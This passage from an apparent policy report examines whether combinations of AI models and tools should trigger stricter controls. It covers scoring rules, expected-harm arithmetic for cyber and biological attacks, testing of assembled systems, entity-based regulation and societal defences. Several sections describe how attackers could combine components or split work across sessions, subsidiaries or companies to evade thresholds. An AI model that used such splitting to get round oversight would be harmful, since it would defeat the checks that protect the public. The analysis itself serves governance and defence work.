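Planning software that ignores these dependencies makes ordinary mistakes, such as starting a step too early. In a test on ToolBench records with realistic delays, a simple workflow planner started 38.2 per cent of the conjunctive steps before everything they needed was ready, and a planner based on an ordinary graph started 21.4 per cent too early. The hypergraph planner never did this because its design rules it out.

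The 42.6 per cent figure shows that steps with several prerequisites are common in tool use. It does not estimate how often safe tools become dangerous together, because the benchmarks contain everyday tasks and Spera did not look for forbidden results in them. To measure that hazard, a researcher would have to start with a list of dangerous outcomes and count how many need several components that have each passed a safety test.

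The count is also uncertain. For ToolBench, an automatic rule identified the dependencies. Two people labelled a sample of 50 records by hand and largely agreed with each other, but their agreement is only indirect evidence that the rule was right. Spera acknowledges that the rule may count too many or too few dependencies. He planned to repeat the study on two further benchmarks with independent labels, but those results were still pending when the paper appeared in March 2026.

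Spera also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He works for Minerva CQ, a company that makes customer-service AI, and a provisional patent on safety checks for modular AI systems covers the paper's methods. This is a reason for caution about the 42.6 per cent figure, which depends on his choice of data and labelling rule. It has no bearing on whether the theorem is true, since any reader can check the three-line proof.

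### The patchwork argument

Tomašev and colleagues call a network of agents a "patchwork" if it has artificial general intelligence (AGI) although no single member does. They expect one to form largely for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for many everyday tasks, so businesses have an incentive to use cheaper models that are good enough and to give each one the tools for its job. Developers then gain by building software that sends each task to a suitable agent. As more specialists join and communication between them becomes easier, the network can do a wider range of tasks, even if no member improves. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the change, and there might be no single developer responsible for the whole network.

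The controlled experiments by Kim and colleagues support part of this argument, because teams did best at financial analysis, the task in Tomašev and colleagues' earlier example. The losses on PlanCraft are a weaker objection than they seem, because a network could give the crafting to one agent and the financial research to several. The statistical model chose the best arrangement 87 per cent of the time, which suggests that software could learn to make such decisions fairly well.

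But a network that always picks its best member for a job can do only what some member could already do. To reach general ability before any single model does, it would also need to handle tasks that no member can do alone, including ones that are hard to divide. The experiments offer little evidence that networks can do this. They also suggest that a team's advantage shrinks as individual models improve, which makes it more likely that one strong model with a good scaffold will reach general ability first. The patchwork argument seems more convincing for cheaper models, whose users have more to gain by combining them.

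### Cheap models in real attacks

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

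The combination therefore seems to have increased the number of attacks more than the range of things attackers can do. A capability threshold based on whether a system can carry out a new kind of attack would not detect this increase, because each attack is familiar. The harm comes from the total, as it did with the small clearances in the Burren. The report does not show how much of the increase was due to the models and how much to the tools, or whether more people had taken up hacking.

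## Should combinations of AI components trigger higher controls?

A regulator that wanted to control combinations of AI components could borrow from the rules for chemicals and radioactive sources. It could give each component a score and add up the scores, as Seveso operators add up ratios, or count together everything that one user can reach, as Part 37 does with sources behind a single barrier. Both rules are hypothetical and do not come from a published proposal. Three other approaches have advocates: testing the whole system before use, checking it against a list of dangerous combinations, and regulating companies by how much they spend on AI.

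### Adding up capability scores

Suppose an assessor scores every component for dangerous ability, and stricter controls apply at a score of 1. One component finds flaws in software, and another turns a known flaw into a working attack. Each scores 0.2 because it can't carry out an attack alone, but together they can. Meanwhile, a publisher runs ten nearly identical translation models, which score 0.15 each because they could translate a dangerous document.

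| Collection | Score of each component | Sum | Stricter controls? | Dangerous together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two attack components | 0.2 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Ten translation models | 0.15 | 1.5 | Yes | No |

Moving the threshold does not help, because it would have to be 0.4 or lower to include the attack components and above 1.5 to exclude the translation models. Counting near-identical models only once would reduce the translation total to 0.15 and allow a threshold of 0.4, but the rule would then cover every harmless pair of components that score 0.2 each. To separate the harmful pairs from the harmless ones, the assessor would have to add a bonus for components that work together, and 100 components make 4,950 pairs. Once the assessor has worked out all those bonuses, the original scores add very little information.

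The main advantage of a sum is that anyone can calculate it without knowing how the components interact. It also suits harms that grow with volume. If one agent can send 1,000 fraudulent messages a day, ten copies can send 10,000. But for such harms, the regulator should count running agents instead of adding up their abilities.

### What expected harm implies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has no rule for combinations of models, but its method helps to show when adding is right. It defines the expected harm from one type of attack as:

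attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

The method then subtracts the harm that would happen without AI and adds up the results for all types of attack. Extra agents increase the number of attempts, so their contributions add. Different tools often affect the probability of success, in which case their contributions can multiply, because an attack may have several stages that must all succeed.

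Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success, and stricter controls apply to anything that at least doubles that chance. One tool makes the first stage 1.8 times as likely to succeed, and another does the same for the third stage. Each tool alone raises the overall chance to 1.8 per cent, below the 2 per cent threshold. Together they raise it to 3.24 per cent, which would trigger the controls.

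A regulator could still use a sum of ratios here by working with logarithms. Each tool covers 0.85 of the distance to a doubling, so the total is 1.70. But if both tools help with the same stage in the same way, an attacker gains nothing from the second, and the sum is too high. If they open two separate routes through one stage, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, the combined chance is 36 per cent, close to the 40 per cent that simple addition gives. The assessor has to know which case applies before choosing how to combine the tools' effects.

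The distinction matters most for biological weapons. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, language models mainly help with information, while biological design tools and automated laboratories help with stages where practical skill and equipment have been the main obstacles. Testing the language model alone would therefore miss much of what the combination could do. The paper suggests one possible trigger, which is that the combination doubles the chance of success, provided the gain comes at the stages that still hold attackers back. Nobody can apply this trigger yet because the necessary estimates for each stage do not exist.

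The paper also multiplies the harm by a factor for how people can get the model. For cyberattacks with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, it gives these figures:

| Access to the model | Multiplier, least skilled attackers | Multiplier, most capable attackers | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
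| Public, with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multipliers are the researchers' own guesses, so the dollar amounts are only illustrations. Open weights have the highest multiplier partly because users can add scaffolds and autonomous tools, so this multiplier is a rough allowance for combinations.

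The same reasoning suggests controlling the component that is hardest to obtain. If an attack needs both an open-weight model and one that only vetted users can reach, few people can carry it out, however widely the open model has spread. Guarding the restricted model may therefore achieve more than adding up the hazards of all the components, at least until an open model can replace it.

### Counting what one session can reach

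Under an access rule, a company would have to assess all the models and tools that one user or agent can call in a single session as one system. A company that gave an agent two models, a place to run code and a payment account would have to assess all four together. If a member of staff had to log in separately to make each payment, the account would not count as part of the system.

This boundary suits agents, because an agent can combine whatever it has permission to call. The company already has a list of those permissions, so compliance would take fairly little work. The company could also stay in the lower tier by withholding permissions the agent does not need, which is good security practice anyway. A request for human approval could count as a lock if the person reads the request.

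But a web browser gives an agent access to thousands of other services, including other models. A strict version of the rule would put almost every agent with a browser in the top tier, and a loose version would leave out the most useful tools.

It is also easy to split work across sessions. Someone with the two attack components could run the first, save the results and paste them into the second in a new session, which takes seconds to start. The regulator could instead count everything a customer uses over 30 days, much as Ireland counted three years of tree planting. Companies would then have to keep detailed records of their customers' work, and the rule would still not cover a customer who divided the work between two companies.

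Even a good boundary determines only which components to consider together. The regulator would still need a way to judge how dangerous the group is.

### Testing the assembled system

The most direct way to judge a group of components is to test it as a whole, as AI companies already do with a model and its tools. Such a test would show that the two attack components are dangerous together and that the ten translation models are not.

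Raman and colleagues recommend something close to this. They warn that tests of individual models can give results that are far too low when models interact, for example when one model's output becomes another's input. They want testers to add plug-in tools and scaffolds when measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to try fine-tuning it when measuring its ability to help with weapons. They would treat a small but detectable gain as a reason to investigate further rather than as a breach of the threshold, so companies would have no reason to avoid sensitive tests.

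Since testing is expensive, the regulator has to choose which systems to test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using training compute as a first filter, and capability tests to decide whether a model needs more safeguards. Risk estimates would help to set the capability thresholds. A system built from finished models involves no new training run, so the regulator would need a different first filter, such as whether the system acts without supervision and has tools that could help cause one of the serious harms.

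Koessler and colleagues also describe limits on risk. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a limit covers combinations of components because it applies whichever parts cause the failure. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues would let them inform decisions but not determine them.

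Test conditions can also change the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a common minimum standard for cyberattacks, which would require stricter safeguards for any model that completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Every model would be tested with the same scaffold and up to 100 million tokens. Of two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Using the same scaffold makes the models comparable, but testers then examine only one combination of model and scaffold, which may not be the most dangerous.

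The number of attempts matters too, because a single success is enough to meet the proposed statistical test. A system that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, and a 92 per cent chance in 50 attempts. Testers would have to fix the number in advance, but a company could still choose a low number unless a regulator set it.

Evaluation results also go out of date. A system with four models that each change monthly and ten tools that each change quarterly changes 88 times a year, and nobody could repeat a full evaluation that often. A regulator could require a new test only when a change adds a new kind of ability, but the company would usually decide whether a change had done so.

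According to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group ARI, the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. If so, developers cannot know whether officials consider the model alone or the model with its tools.

### Listing dangerous combinations

A regulator could instead check each system against Spera's list of minimal unsafe sets. The list would include the two attack components but not the translation models. A company whose system contained a listed set would also learn which components it could remove to make the system safe.

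The cost of compiling the list depends on what the assessor already knows. An assessor who knows nothing about how capabilities interact has to test every combination. The table assumes 100 capabilities and one hour for each test:

| Capabilities in each combination | Number of combinations | One test at a time | 1,000 tests at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 206 days | 5 hours |
| 3 | 161,700 | 18 years | 7 days |
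| 4 | 3,921,225 | 447 years | 163 days |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 8,600 years | 8.6 years |

A well-funded laboratory could test all the pairs and probably all the groups of three, but not much more, especially if people had to review the results.

If the assessor already knows which capabilities produce which others, a computer can list the smallest dangerous sets, but the list may still be enormous. Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps, with two interchangeable tools for each step. There are only 40 tools, but an attacker can choose either tool at every step, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) smallest dangerous sets.

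The assessor can check a particular system without the list. Spera's closure calculation takes time roughly proportional to the size of the description. In this example, the description has 41 rules, of which 40 link a tool to its step and one links all the steps to the result. The assessor can also add candidate tools one at a time and repeat the calculation to find which additions would make a safe system dangerous.

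Discovering the rules is much harder than calculating with them. Spera suggests learning them from records of agents at work. His upper bound on the number of records needed grows as n²ᵏ for n capabilities and rules with up to k prerequisites. For 100 capabilities and rules with up to two prerequisites, n²ᵏ is 100⁴, or 100 million, before allowing for the accuracy required. Elsewhere he calls this kind of learning an open problem. Records of everyday work would also contain few examples of the results a regulator wants to prevent.

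A more practical approach is to start from known harms and ask specialists what each one requires. Toxicologists do something similar when they pay special attention to combinations of azoles and pyrethroids. Starting from known harms keeps the number of combinations manageable but leaves out any the specialists have not thought of.

Publishing the list would also tell attackers what to combine. If the regulator kept the details secret, companies would need the regulator or an approved tester to check their systems.

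### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers instead of particular models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Duties might begin when a company's total annual spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. They estimate that five to ten US companies work at the frontier. The US already regulates banking and insurance this way, because risky products in those industries change quickly.

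Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is partly about combinations, because a threshold for each model's training compute doesn't count what scaffolds and computing power during use contribute. It can also miss capable small models such as o1-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024. O1-mini was better at programming than many larger models, but it almost certainly used too little training compute to come under SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. A threshold based on a company's total spending would count the money spent on o1-mini.

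Their spending rule also avoids a difficult question about inheritance. Suppose a company uses a model above the compute threshold to discover a more efficient design, then uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. A law based on training compute must specify whether the new model belongs in the upper tier because of its design's origin. Under a spending rule, the company has the same duties for both models.

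CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* defends training compute for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler, including that it spares small developers. A spending rule would spare them too, so the disagreement is mainly about how well compute still reflects ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that regulators could follow progress while it depended on ever larger training runs, because those runs need scarce chips and energy. Developers can build a better scaffold without these resources.

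The spending rule only partly solves the problem of combinations. If the limit were $1 billion a year, the rule would exempt a start-up that spent $20 million turning open models into an attack tool, as well as two companies that each spent $600 million on products that were dangerous together. Companies above the limit would have to look for dangerous combinations, but the rule doesn't specify how. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the specific duties open, so a legislature could combine their rule with tests of assembled systems.

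The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Such a body could test its members' products together, which would be difficult for any one company to arrange. Critics fear that the industry would control it or that its rules would be stifling. It would also have little control over scaffolds if most of the people who build them were not members.

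### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. No custodian can then recall the model or see what the user has connected to it, whereas a chemical plant has an operator who can count the tanks. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods.

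The best time to act is therefore before release, while the developer still has control. Raman and colleagues recommend a wider safety margin for open models, such as a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also warn against judging each open release only by the risk it adds to that of previous releases. A 10 per cent increase in risk may seem acceptable each time, but ten such increases compound to 159 per cent.

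A threshold at half the dangerous level leaves room for later tools that double a model's ability, but not for larger gains. The Strands Agents scaffold, for example, reportedly more than tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3. Gains on dangerous tasks may be smaller, but no fixed margin can cover every future tool. The regulator would also have to protect anything an attacker still needs from others, such as a stronger hosted model or a laboratory's services.

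### Components from several companies

When a system contains parts from several companies, each supplier may know only its own part. The assembler is the obvious party to hold responsible, because it can see and test the whole system. Rules could also require suppliers to share their test results, much as neighbouring chemical sites have to exchange information about their hazards. This approach would work for a business that builds a research assistant from four models, but not for someone who does the same at home and tells nobody.

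Raman and colleagues want the developers of frontier models, not the businesses that use them, to remain responsible for estimating the risk of single catastrophic events. Developers usually have more money and expertise, but they cannot test systems that others have not built yet. Developers and assemblers could divide the work. A developer would test its model with common tools and tell customers which tools it had covered, and an assembler would test only what went beyond those tools.

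### The burden on harmless systems

Most combinations are harmless, so even an accurate screening rule would flag many harmless ones. Suppose companies deploy a million systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and a rule flags 95 per cent of the dangerous systems and 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 95 dangerous systems and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged system in a hundred would be dangerous.

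That would be unacceptable if every flagged system had to stay off the market, but reasonable if the company only had to run a short standard test. Crossing a threshold for combinations should therefore trigger such a test first, and only systems that do badly in it should face heavier duties.

A regulator could also exempt minor components, as the Seveso Directive's 2 per cent rule does for some small stocks. The exemption should depend on what a component does rather than on its danger score, because a memory tool might score zero on its own and still let an agent finish a long attack.

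### Splitting a system to avoid the rule

A company could divide a system between subsidiaries, accounts or data centres to stay below a threshold. Other laws address this either by adding together what related parties do, as California does with affiliates' revenue, or by prohibiting deliberate splitting, as US banking law does. A prohibition can also cover arrangements that nobody foresaw when the rule was written.

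Neither remedy does much to stop an attacker who splits the work between two companies, because each company may see only requests that look harmless. Companies could compare records of suspicious customers, with some loss of privacy, but none would have records from a model running on the attacker's own computer.

A test of the assembled system is harder to avoid than a score or an access rule, because two components can still do the same things together after a company transfers one of them to a subsidiary. But the regulator would need the power to order a joint test and a reason to suspect that the components belonged together.

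### Defences outside the model

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour a broad range of defences besides aligning the models. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these defences and argue that it must become central.

Their argument is especially strong for combinations, because many defences work whatever the attacker has assembled. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer designed it with one model or four. A software patch closes a flaw however the attacker found it. The regulator therefore does not have to predict the combination or rely on a custodian, which an open-weight model does not have.

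*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme of this kind for biological threats. It covers prevention, detection, attribution, response and resilience, and includes screening of DNA orders and continuous biological monitoring. It also covers the governance of general-purpose AI models and specialised biological tools, so controls on models and defences in society can be parts of the same programme.

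How much the defences can achieve depends on the threat. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that if defensive uses of AI prevented 75 per cent of the extra harm from common attacks, such as phishing and ordinary malware, the total for a publicly available model would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion a year. Preventing all the extra harm from common attacks would still leave about $18 billion a year, nearly all of it from more sophisticated break-ins at companies. These figures are as uncertain as the multipliers, but they suggest that controls on the more capable systems would still be needed even with defences against common attacks.

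Raman and colleagues would set firm limits earlier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences are often slower and more expensive to build than software patches. By the same reasoning, a regulator with limited money for testing combinations of AI components should start with the combinations that could help someone make such a weapon.
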